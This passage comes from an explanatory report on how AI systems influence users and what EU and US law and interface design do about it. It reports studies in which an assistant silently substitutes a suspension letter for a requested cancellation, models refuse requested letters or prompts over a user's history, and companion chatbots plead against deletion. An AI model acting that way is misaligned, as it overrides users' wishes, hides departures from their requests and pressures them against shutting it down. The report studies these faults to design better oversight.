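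Outside tests can find causes that a model's own account leaves out. The Oxford researchers recreated a feature on the social network X in which the Grok model explains posts, and found that it was more supportive of posts opposing abortion than of posts defending abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". This kind of test shows what would change a particular system's behaviour, which neither a general warning nor the model's own account is sure to show. But the researchers needed many posts and control over the instructions, which a person reading one explanation on a phone does not have.

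### Which aids improve judgment

The aids that worked gave people either something they could check or a reason to check it.

| Aid | Effect | Who benefits most | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning about bias | No measurable protection | No group identified | Little effort, but possibly false reassurance |
| Fluent explanation | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Users of a system that is nearly always right | Errors become more convincing |
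| Sources, or an explanation that is easy to check | Less acceptance of wrong advice | People with the time and knowledge to check | Time, and effort to find good sources |
| Highlighting of doubtful claims | More errors spotted | People looking up facts | Needs a reliable estimate of confidence |
| Payment with immediate feedback | Better at telling right advice from wrong | Both frequent and infrequent AI users | Someone must know the right answer |
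| Deciding before seeing advice | Less overreliance, though advice still has influence | People who enjoy effortful thinking | More effort and lower satisfaction |

The evidence is strongest for short tasks with a correct answer. The autocomplete and Anthropic experiments found strong influence on users' opinions and choices of method, and no aid in the table has yet reduced that influence in a controlled test. Asking the model for opposing arguments is a reasonable precaution in these cases, but a model with a consistent bias may produce weak ones, so a person or a differently built system would be a better source.

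Whether an aid is worth using also depends on how much time and effort it takes. Making people decide first for every routine email would waste the time the assistant saves, and they would soon look for a way around it. A few minutes of unaided thought are worthwhile for a medical choice or an essay meant to express the writer's own view.

Users cannot make their own decision first when a stimulator adjusts within milliseconds or an attention manager hides the message in question. Feedback is easier to adapt to these systems. The patient can compare a symptom diary with the device's record of stimulation, and the accountant can review a sample of delayed messages each week and mark the ones she would have wanted immediately.

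## What the law requires

A patient can compare a symptom diary with a stimulator's record only if somebody supplies the record, and the law determines whether anybody must. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules for AI systems. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop systems or sell them under their own names, and on deployers, who use systems under their own authority. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity.

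A hospital that treats patients with an AI-controlled stimulator is normally a deployer, and the patient is not. Someone who writes private letters with an AI assistant isn't a deployer either, although a freelance journalist who uses the same assistant for work is. The distinction matters because providers owe much of the required information to deployers.

| Provision | Who must do what | For whom | Applies from |
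|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers must not sell or use certain manipulative systems | Anyone the system could harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must supply information | Deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems must make human oversight possible | People whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
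| Article 50 | Providers must disclose AI interaction and mark generated content; deployers must disclose some uses | Users, readers and people exposed to the system | 2 August 2026, with marking by 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Article 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions | People whom the decision affects | 2 August 2026 on paper |

### When a stimulator is a high-risk system

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI-based medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, such as brain implants. A general writing assistant is not normally high-risk, so its provider usually has no obligations under these articles.

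For the Act to apply, a stimulator also has to meet its definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Medtronic's stimulator follows thresholds that a clinician sets, so it probably falls outside the Act. The Act would cover a stimulator whose controller learned its rule from data.

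Patients with such a device would still have to wait, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules when technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. A type and model already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company sells its first learned stimulator in July 2028, a private clinic could implant an identical one in 2031 without the company having to meet the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may help patients in public hospitals.

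The requirements could also narrow before they take effect. The amendments allow the European Commission to limit them where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Lawmakers have already moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in it, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the medical-device rules and the list that brings those devices under the Act. If medical devices were also moved out, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

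### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
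3. These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made, or have that impairment as their aim.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines list brain-computer interfaces among the technologies that increase the risk of subliminal manipulation. In their example, a player controls a game with headgear that detects brain activity, and AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal bank details or intimate information. The ban covers such significantly harmful uses, but not brain interfaces that are safe and respect privacy and autonomy. Because the example is mainly about extracting secrets, it is less useful for judging a device that changes what its user wants.

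The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback that rewards those techniques. Alice's assistant, which learned to support her unhealthy eating, could therefore fall under the ban if it harmed her health seriously enough. A provider can avoid liability under the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

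Biased autocomplete would be much harder to prohibit. Writers who used it moved towards its position without noticing, which comes close to the guidelines' description of influence people are unaware of. But a shift in opinion is not yet a decision, and significant harm to any one writer would be hard to show. The same suggestions might be prohibited if they led someone to make a ruinous investment. Under the guidelines, authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

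The Act's preamble allows the use of stimulators in lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. This protects ordinary deep brain stimulation, which works without the patient noticing each pulse. The protection is less clear for the stimulation of reward circuits that the imaginary patient X never accepted. Even if that stimulation is not protected, an authority would have to show that the device used a prohibited technique and distorted a decision, and that significant harm was at least likely.

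Anyone, including people the system hasn't affected, can complain to the national authority that enforces the ban. There is little experience of how well this works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission reviewed the prohibitions in May 2026 and found it too early to assess them, and that several countries had not yet appointed authorities.

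### Information and oversight run to the clinic

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* (2026) requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and the data used to train and test it. These details would help the clinicians who wanted to know whether a controller's training data included patients like theirs. The instructions must also list any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance.

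All of this information is for deployers. The manufacturer of a learned stimulator could satisfy Article 13 by giving the hospital clear instructions, even if the patient never saw them. Medical consent law may require the hospital to pass some of the information on to the patient, but the patient cannot demand it from the manufacturer under Article 13.

Oversight has a similar structure. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* (2026) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it:

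- understand its abilities and limits and watch for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

These abilities largely correspond to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The pause function on Medtronic's device would be a good way to meet the last item. However, the deployer chooses the overseers. A hospital could give the patient part of the role, but Article 14 doesn't require it to. A manufacturer could therefore comply by giving the clinician full access to settings and recordings and the patient much less.

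The second item requires awareness of overreliance. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since warnings about biased autocomplete did not measurably protect writers. The article also requires the system to allow monitoring and intervention, so a provider who only printed a warning would not comply.

The duty on AI literacy also does not cover patients. Since the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers have to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate systems for them, so a clinic can meet the duty by training its nurses. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

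### Disclosure and explanation

Article 50 protects users directly by requiring providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). Users of a writing assistant usually know this already, and the provider doesn't have to tell them if its suggestions lean towards one side of an issue.

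Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated content. The European Commission (2026) lists spelling and grammar correction among the exceptions for standard editing. The law firm Covington reports that the draft guidelines of May 2026 treated translations and summaries as substantive changes that need a mark. Autocomplete that suggests whole phrases also seems to go beyond standard editing. A mark helps readers and software recognise AI-generated text, but it doesn't help the writer judge whether a suggestion has changed their mind.

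Deployers have separate disclosure duties, including one for systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that deployers must tell people about such a system no later than when it is first used on them. This could apply to an attention manager that infers frustration from a user's typing or heartbeat. Disclosure would not make the system lawful for an employer to use, however, because the Act generally bans emotion recognition at work unless it serves medical or safety reasons. If the accountant bought the same software for purely private use, the workplace ban would not apply. The provider would still have to meet the high-risk requirements once they take effect, but there would be no deployer to inform her.

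The right to an explanation has the same gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* (2026) lets people ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful account of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

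The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover a medical stimulator that is high-risk as a regulated product, unless it also has a use listed in Annex III. Its patient cannot rely on the article to learn why stimulation rose at dinner. A person whose essay changed with the help of autocomplete has no claim either, because no deployer made a decision about them. The article would be more useful to the accountant if her employer used data from her attention manager to refuse her a promotion, since Annex III includes systems that evaluate workers. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

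The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so it is doubtful whether anyone, even the accountant, can use the right before December 2027.

### What medical-device law adds

The European Union's medical-device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires implant manufacturers to supply information for the patient, including warnings, precautions, the device's expected lifetime and any necessary follow-up. Hospitals must make this information available to the patient, along with a card that identifies the implant. These requirements apply to threshold-based stimulators as well as those that use machine learning. They entitle patients to general safety information, but not to an explanation of particular adjustments.

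The regulation also covers some equipment without a medical purpose, including devices that alter brain activity by sending currents or magnetic fields through the skull. It can therefore cover a headset sold to improve concentration. It usually does not cover software that improves concentration by delaying messages, unless the maker sells it for a medical purpose such as treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

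In the EU, later changes to an implant that could affect its safety or performance need approval from the independent body that assessed it. Under the AI Act, a learning system doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start. Article 13 requires the provider to describe those changes to the deployer, but the Act gives the patient no matching right to hear about them.

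The United States has a similar arrangement. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they seek authorisation for a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. FDA guidance recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts:

- a description of the intended changes;
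- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance covers both changes a device makes automatically for one patient and updates for all users. A plan for X's stimulator might allow its algorithm to adjust a threshold within a tested range. If the plan didn't mention other brain circuits, the manufacturer could not treat a switch to them as approved. The plan would set a boundary much like the one a patient could set through consent.

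But the manufacturer negotiates this boundary with the FDA. The guidance recommends that manufacturers use labelling to tell users about the plan and about changes that affect them. Manufacturers are bound by the statute and the terms of an authorisation, but not by the guidance. Under liability law in most US states, the maker of a prescription device can usually meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is then expected to advise the patient.

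*Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag et al., 2025) reviewed clinical studies of closed-loop devices and found that researchers generally met formal requirements but rarely examined ethical questions explicitly. Ethics committee approval and signed consent forms are necessary protections, but they do not show whether anyone asked how patients felt about automatic changes or what would happen if a device altered their priorities. Researchers may have discussed these questions without publishing the discussions, so the review may understate how much they considered them.

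### Laws on neural data

Several jurisdictions have passed laws that protect recordings of brain activity. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a broader recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

| Text | Status | Main protection | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Binding | Companies need consent to process neural data as sensitive data | The data must be used, or intended for use, to identify someone |
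| California, 2024 | Binding | Consumers can see and delete neural data and limit some uses of it | Excludes information inferred from non-neural data |
| Montana, 2025 | Binding | Companies need consent to collect and share data from neurotechnology | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Binding | Companies need consent to process neural data as sensitive data | Covers only the central nervous system |
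| Chile's constitution, amended in 2021 | Binding | The law must especially protect brain activity and information from it | Leaves details to legislation and courts |
| UNESCO's recommendation, 2025 | Not binding | Calls for mental privacy, informed consent and protection against manipulation | Gives users no right they can enforce |

How much these laws help depends on their definitions. If the accountant's attention manager estimates her workload from her typing, the estimate is not neural data in California, though it may still be personal data. If a headset makes the same estimate from her brain waves, the recording is neural data. Both systems could reach the same conclusion about her and delay the same messages, so a law meant to protect mental privacy has little reason to treat the conclusions so differently.

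The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is broader in this respect, because it covers any information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to health data. It also entitles people to a copy of their data, normally within a month. A European with an epilepsy implant could use this right to ask for recordings the manufacturer holds. The American patients Zhu and Marathe interviewed had to wait for their next appointment. US medical-privacy law gives patients access to records held by healthcare providers and insurers, but a device maker may be neither.

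Chile has applied its protection to a consumer device. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The court relied on the amended constitution together with existing rights to privacy and to physical and psychological integrity. The case is good evidence that explicit protection can have practical effects, though it doesn't show that Girardi would have lost without it.

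Data laws control what companies do with brain recordings, but mostly don't limit what a device may do to the brain. A stimulator could keep all its data inside the implant and still change its user's mood in a way they never agreed to.

UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology advises against using it on children for non-medical purposes, warns against monitoring employees' brains, and calls for clear information about products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Member states must submit the text to their national authorities and report on what they do about it, but they don't have to enact its proposals. A user whose device doesn't comply with the recommendation would have to bring a claim under some other law.

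### Whether people need new mental rights

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposes four rights. Cognitive liberty would let people decide whether to use neurotechnology and refuse its coercive use. Mental privacy would protect brain data. Mental integrity would protect against harmful and unauthorised changes to brain activity, and psychological continuity would protect personal identity against alteration without consent. The last two rights cover interventions that data laws do not, including the new stimulation that X received.

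Supporters of an explicit right argue that older rights developed when nobody could record or alter brain activity so directly. Courts have said little about how freedom of thought applies to a brain stimulator, and a company may not recognise its obligations until a law states them. An explicit right would also give legislators a reason to act before many people are harmed.

Critics reply that existing human rights already provide much of this protection. International law protects freedom of thought, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects physical and mental integrity. The European Court of Human Rights treats psychological integrity as part of private life. Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, warns against adding rights without first working out what existing ones require. New rights can duplicate old ones and make the old ones seem narrower than they are. New rights also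 need precise limits, because advertising, teaching and psychotherapy all change people's minds, and a right against every unwanted influence would be unworkable.

Critics of a new right have the stronger case on privacy and on stimulation without consent, because existing rights provide a basis for protecting people in both areas and legislators can fill in the details. Supporters have a better case on gradual changes to a person's motives, where it is harder to say which existing right applies and what would count as a violation. But a new right would still need a test for distinguishing a change the user accepts from one the system has taught them to accept. It would also have to identify who is responsible for the change, which is contested for self-learning devices.

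Neither side's proposal alone would close the gaps in the AI Act. Human rights mainly bind states, so a patient who wants information from a manufacturer usually needs legislation that requires the manufacturer to provide it. Legislators could extend Article 13 to require plain instructions for anyone whose body or mind a high-risk system acts on, and extend Article 86 to cover significant automatic interventions as well as deployers' decisions. The manufacturer of a stimulator would then have to give the patient a list of planned changes, and the clinic would have to explain any adjustment that caused serious trouble. These amendments would not help users of writing assistants, which are not normally high-risk. A duty to test the assistants for consistent political or commercial bias and publish the results would help those users more than another notice that they are using AI.

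## Where interfaces fall short and what could replace them

A legal duty to allow oversight only helps if the interface lets people notice what a system is doing and change it. The interfaces of attention managers, chatbots and brain devices often do not. Companies have partly fixed some of these faults, so older complaints need checking against current products.

### No sign that the system is acting

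Talypova and Wintersberger point out that people using a background system may not know whether it has already begun to influence them. An attention manager can address this with a small icon that shows at a glance how many messages the system is holding.

An icon is not enough when a system changes the content of someone's work. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 people managed a fictional investment with an AI assistant that gave scripted replies. They first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting the investment. After a major backer withdrew, all participants decided to pull out and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change.

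Of these 60 people, 52 (86.7%) sent a letter, but only seven (11.7%) sent the cancellation they had asked for. The other 45 sent the suspension letter, and 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The full letter was on the screen, so anyone who read it closely could have caught the change. Yet when participants rated how much the assistant tried to change their minds, they gave this one similarly low ratings to the one that obeyed. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any important departure from the user's request outside the document and ask for approval. A line above the letter such as "You asked to cancel. This draft suspends instead" would be enough to disclose the change.

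ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from one conversation to later ones, has a milder form of the fault. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of 2,050 memories from 80 users' chat histories without a detectable request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's earlier assurance that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Automatic saving is not necessarily concealed, and OpenAI's documentation did say that it could happen. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a list of sources may now appear below a reply that draws on personal information, though it may omit some of what shaped the reply.

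### Explanations that interrupt or come too late

If an attention manager announces and explains each message it delays, the announcement interrupts the user just as the message would have. Talypova and Wintersberger use this conflict between explanation and concentration to show that explanation methods designed for separate requests can be counterproductive in AI that runs continuously. But if the manager explains its delays later, some explanations will arrive when the message no longer matters.

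Timed summaries are a compromise. If messages arrive evenly through the day, then a message the manager should have let through waits on average

average wait = time between summaries / 2

Over an eight-hour day, hourly summaries interrupt the user eight times, and messages wait an average of 30 minutes. Summaries every four hours interrupt the user twice, but the average wait rises to two hours. No interval keeps both interruptions and waits low, so urgent messages need a separate route.

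| Form of explanation | When it interrupts | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of each delay | Every time | Rare delays with high stakes | Defeats the purpose of delaying |
| Timed summary | A few times a day | Catching mistakes the same day | Too late for urgent messages |
| Log | Never | Checking past decisions | Useless if nobody opens it |
| Explanation on request | Never, because the user starts it | Understanding one surprising delay | The user must already know of the delay |

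These forms work best together. The accountant could let her daughter's school through at all times, read a summary at lunch, and ask about any entry that surprises her. Apple computers already offer part of this arrangement. Their Reduce Interruptions setting reads the content of notifications and silences the less important ones. iDownloadBlog's *How to use the Reduce Interruptions Focus on iPhone, iPad, and Mac* notes that users can find the silenced notifications in the Notification Center at any time.

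Experiments suggest that better timing helps. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode in a simulated self-driving car while watching the road or using a phone. One voice assistant commented on every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Participants found the selective assistant more appropriate and much less disruptive, and trusted both about equally. But the researchers had chosen every response in advance, so the experiment does not show that a system could pick the right moments by itself.

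*Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (2026), a study of notifications in a mixed-reality headset, reports that participants had less mental workload and frustration with adaptive notifications than with the default ones. But their preference for the adaptive system weakened as it misclassified more messages.

### No record of gradual influence

A gradual change can go unnoticed even in a complete log, because each of 5,000 delays may look reasonable on its own. Common AI evaluations have a similar limitation. Talypova and Wintersberger observe that researchers often measure how frequently people follow a system's advice, which works for separate decisions but poorly for continuous influence.

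A more useful record would show trends. Once a month, the manager could chart each sender group's average delay and the accountant's reply times, next to the priorities she wrote down when she installed it. It could also deliver a random 5% of routine messages immediately. If she answers those promptly but takes days to answer the delayed ones, the delays are probably slowing her replies. If she gradually stops answering both, her own priorities may have changed, though the chart cannot show whether the manager caused it. Nobody appears to have tested this design, and a user with few messages would need many months to see a pattern.

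Existing records mostly describe how the system represents the user. OpenAI says some ChatGPT plans keep a version history of saved memories. A user could see from this history that the stored description of their political views had changed, but not whether their conversations with ChatGPT had changed those views.

### Settings that offer only on and off

Some devices give their users little more than an on/off switch. Many of the patients Merner and colleagues followed came to want nothing more, but such limited control is a fault when a user wants only part of a system's help and has to accept all of it or none.

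Commercial attention managers can offer more than this choice. In Apple's Reduce Interruptions, users can set a schedule and name people and apps to allow, and Apple says the AI won't override their settings for notifications they have specifically allowed or silenced. Giving the user's explicit rules priority over the system's estimate is a sound principle for other products too.

But rules about people, apps and hours can't express every reason for holding a message. The accountant may want a client's messages held unless they concern today's deadline, and a rule based on the sender's name would hold all of them or none. She could state the rule in ordinary language and have the manager show her how it would have sorted last week's messages. Checking the rule's effects this way is easier than predicting them. *Non-urgent Messages* recommends offering manual control alongside adaptive modes,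 because people differ in how much they fear missing something.

### No way to correct an inference about oneself

According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the ChatGPT memories they studied contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in making major career decisions. A language model assigned the labels, so the share is approximate. About 84% of the memories had direct support in what users had written, which is reassuring about accuracy, but roughly 330 did not, and even an accurate memory can become outdated.

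Users of ChatGPT can now correct many of these inferences. According to OpenAI, users can highlight a passage in a summary of remembered information and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again". The second option leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, a user may also have to delete the chat it came from and any files that repeat it. The summary also omits some details, and users will find it hard to correct inferences they can't see.

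Dash and colleagues propose warning people earlier. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts which sensitive memories a question might create and suggests a different wording. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented the sensitive inference. However, the models that imitated ChatGPT's memory produced memories only about 60% similar to the real ones, so the tool could miss some inferences and warn about others that ChatGPT wouldn't make.

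Accurate information about a user's past can also mislead an assistant about what they want now. Yang collected public complaints about this. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt, but the assistant refused, listed the user's earlier "final" attempts that day and called the requests procrastination. To study this systematically, Yang had six language models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the earlier conversation. The models withheld it in 73 of 270 runs. When five of the models received the same requests without any history, they complied all 130 times.

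Compliance ranged from four of 45 runs for one model to all 45 for another, and newer versions may behave differently. When the executive later asked for their opinion, the models gave one based on the history in 268 of 270 runs, even when they had complied without objection. An assistant can therefore remember a user's history, and offer a view when asked, without treating that history as a reason to disobey.

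*CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant that draws the user's reasoning as an editable graph and keeps the user's statements separate from the assistant's guesses. Someone planning a trip may first say that they prefer cheap hotels and later that they would pay more for verified cleanliness. A list of preferences might record these statements as conflicting, or replace the first with the second. The graph can show that the user prefers cheap hotels unless paying more would get them verified cleanliness.

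The assistant's suggestions go into a draft plan and enter the user's graph only after the user confirms them. To avoid constant questions, the software scores each uncertain piece of reasoning m:

I(m) = a × uncertainty + b × centrality + c × (1 − evidence coverage) + d × transfer risk

Centrality measures how much else depends on that piece, evidence coverage measures how well the user's statements support it, and transfer risk covers reasoning carried over from another task. The weights a to d are fixed. If the highest-scoring piece passes a threshold, the assistant asks about it, with at most one such question per turn. Users can also correct a single link in the graph without restating the whole request, and review how the graph has changed.

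Twelve experienced users of language models tried CogInstrument and an ordinary chat interface built on the same model. On a seven-point scale, their ratings for trust and control averaged 5.71 with CogInstrument's graph and 3.25 with the chat. They also found the graph more mentally demanding, and a standard usability questionnaire showed no advantage for it. The study is good evidence that the graph made these users feel more in control, though its novelty may have contributed. It doesn't show that they planned better, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the finished plans. Nor did they measure how accurately the software extracted people's reasoning. They warn that "representation fatigue" could outweigh the benefits in quick or simple tasks.

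### Measures that reward ease

Companies can easily measure how quickly a user finishes a task or how often they accept a suggestion. It is much harder to measure whether the user has learned anything or made a decision they will stand by. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tries to test for behaviour that affects these longer-term goals. The researchers ran 48,540 conversations between simulated users and ten language models, and used another model to judge whether helpful behaviour was present or harmful behaviour absent.

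| Area | Helpful behaviour present | Harmful behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". A user would probably rate that answer highly on the night of the deadline.

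These figures come from tests in which simulated users deliberately pushed the models towards bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often models harm people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues stress that they measured the models' behaviour, not its effects on anyone. The automated judge agreed with the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. All ten models failed every test of avoiding one kind of intrusion into users' planning, and because this result is so uniform, the researchers want to audit the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

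Some of the tests also depend on a disputed idea of what users should want. In another conversation, a simulated user was choosing between two jobs. The model offered a way to compare them, but the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer. The model replied, "Turn down this offer." The researchers count this as deciding for the user. Yet people often ask a knowledgeable friend for a straight answer, and refusing one can be condescending. The stronger criticism is that the reply expressed more certainty than the model's information justified, which the model admitted when challenged.

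### Neuroadaptive overfitting

An adaptive system can make the problem worse by learning from convenient measures. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". It occurs when a system's assistance changes over repeated use and improves a short-term measure while harming a lasting goal that someone specified beforehand:

change in short-term performance > 0, while change in lasting goal < 0

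Nagarajan developed the idea for BCIs and related devices, but it also applies to the attention manager. Suppose the accountant dismisses most messages from junior colleagues when she is busy, and the manager learns to hold more of them. Over three months, her interruptions fall from 30 a day to 12, and the manager's own measure improves. That measure doesn't capture the share of colleagues' questions she answers the same day, which falls from 90% to 60% even though she had named helping them as a goal.

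If the manager had filtered that strictly from the first day, Nagarajan would call it over-assistance, because the filter never adapted. The harm to her colleagues could be the same, but a fixed filter only needs a different setting. An adaptive one will drift back after it is reset unless it learns from something besides her dismissals.

To prevent this, Nagarajan proposes a supervisory "gate" that decides how much help to give at each moment:

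mode = π(E, U, S, F, G)

Here π is the rule that selects the mode. E is the evidence for what the user intends, U the uncertainty, S the stakes, F the user's state (such as fatigue), and G the goals that the user or clinician has set. In fast mode, the system acts immediately. In guarded mode, it limits its action or offers alternatives. In slow mode, it asks for explicit confirmation, leaves the effort to the user, or hands back control.

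| Input | Lifting a cup at home with a robotic arm | Choosing a meal with a speech BCI | Lifting a cup in therapy after a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Clear signal | Signal fits "soup" and "soap" | Clear signal |
| Uncertainty | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Stakes | Low | Low | Lost practice if the robot does the work |
| User's state | Tired | Rested | Rested |
| Goal | Drink | Get the right meal | Regain use of the arm |
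| Mode | Fast: complete the movement | Guarded: show both words, with "soup" first | Slow: let the patient try before helping |

The two people lifting cups produce equally clear signals, but they need different amounts of help because one wants a drink and the other wants to recover a skill. The right amount of help can also depend on the stakes. For the patient whose "not ready" could come out as "now ready", the gate should switch to slow mode and prompt her to confirm, even if the language prior strongly favours one word.

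A mood stimulator is harder to fit into this scheme because it cannot keep asking the patient for confirmation. For such devices, Nagarajan suggests cautious updates, safe default settings and clinician oversight. Slow mode could then mean staying within the agreed treatment while a doctor reviews the recordings.

Nagarajan's proposal is conceptual and untested, and it leaves open how the gate should weigh its inputs. Fatigue is one difficulty, since a tired user needs more help but is also less likely to catch a mistake. The gate must also detect high stakes, which a decoder cannot do from the word "now" alone. And if the gate learns from users' reactions, someone who approves every confirmation without reading it could train it to stop requesting confirmation, which would reproduce the original fault.

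A useful first experiment would run the same recorded brain signals through three versions of a speech BCI: the decoder alone, the decoder with sentence completion, and the decoder with sentence completion that prompts the user when its confidence is low. Because the signals are identical, differences in whether users endorse the words as their own would come from the assistance. Nagarajan recommends this kind of comparison, and longer studies of what people retain when the help is reduced.

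### Deliberate friction and the right to choose speed

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue for deliberately adding friction. They would show users a structured disagreement between AI systems, one of which plays devil's advocate, instead of one polished answer. They distinguish this from cluttered screens and slow responses, which tire people without helping them think. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, and they acknowledge that the restless eye movements they would measure could mean confusion as easily as careful analysis. They report no experiment with users. In earlier experiments, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, though people liked the most effective versions least.

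Even a question can stop people from acting. In Yang's experiment, one version of the assistant asked whether participants wanted to hear its view before it wrote the cancellation letter. Only 60.7% went on to send a letter, compared with 88.3% when the assistant complied at once. Some of those who stopped may have welcomed the chance to reconsider, and others may have lost the drive to continue. The experiment can't show which decision was better for them, so it supports asking only when a mistake would do serious harm.

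Small delays add up for a disabled user. The man who used a speech BCI at home produced 183,060 sentences in nearly two years. Spending five extra seconds to confirm each one would have taken him about 254 hours, while confirming one in 20 would have taken about 13 hours. A paralysed person should not have to confirm that they meant every casual remark, since most people can speak without doing so.

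Nagarajan accepts that some users will prefer speed to fine control. They should be able to choose a mode in advance for each kind of task, such as fast for chatting and slow for payments, and change their minds later. Their choice carries less weight when mistakes affect someone else, or when they have never seen what kinds of mistake the fast mode makes. Other people can also do some of the checking. A nurse who receives the answer "I am now ready" can ask again in different words, which takes a few seconds and saves the patient from a confirmation step in all their other conversations.

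### Stopping and returning to unaided work

Some of the public reports that Yang collected describe companion chatbots that begged their users not to delete them, and one user put off a deletion as a result. The reports cannot show how common this is, since people rarely post about deletions that go smoothly. An exit control should work without a conversation in which the system can try to talk the user out of leaving.

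Most products have some way to stop, such as the pause function on Medtronic's stimulator. In ChatGPT, users can turn memory off or start a temporary chat without personalisation. But turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and OpenAI says the system may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. ChatGPT also continues to use limited personal context for safety. Users who want to stop completely therefore have to know which data remains after they turn memory off.

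Developers could test a system's exit as they test any other function. For an attention manager, they could time how long new users take to turn it off, then check that every held message appears and that the filter stays off after a restart.

Returning to unaided work is a separate problem, because habits can outlast the system, as they did for the people who classified images with a biased AI. Nagarajan's proposal to withdraw assistance under controlled conditions would help. The accountant could switch her manager off for one week every few months, then compare her concentration and replies to colleagues with those from the weeks before. Finding that she copes well without it, or that she needs it more than she thought, would help her decide whether to keep it.

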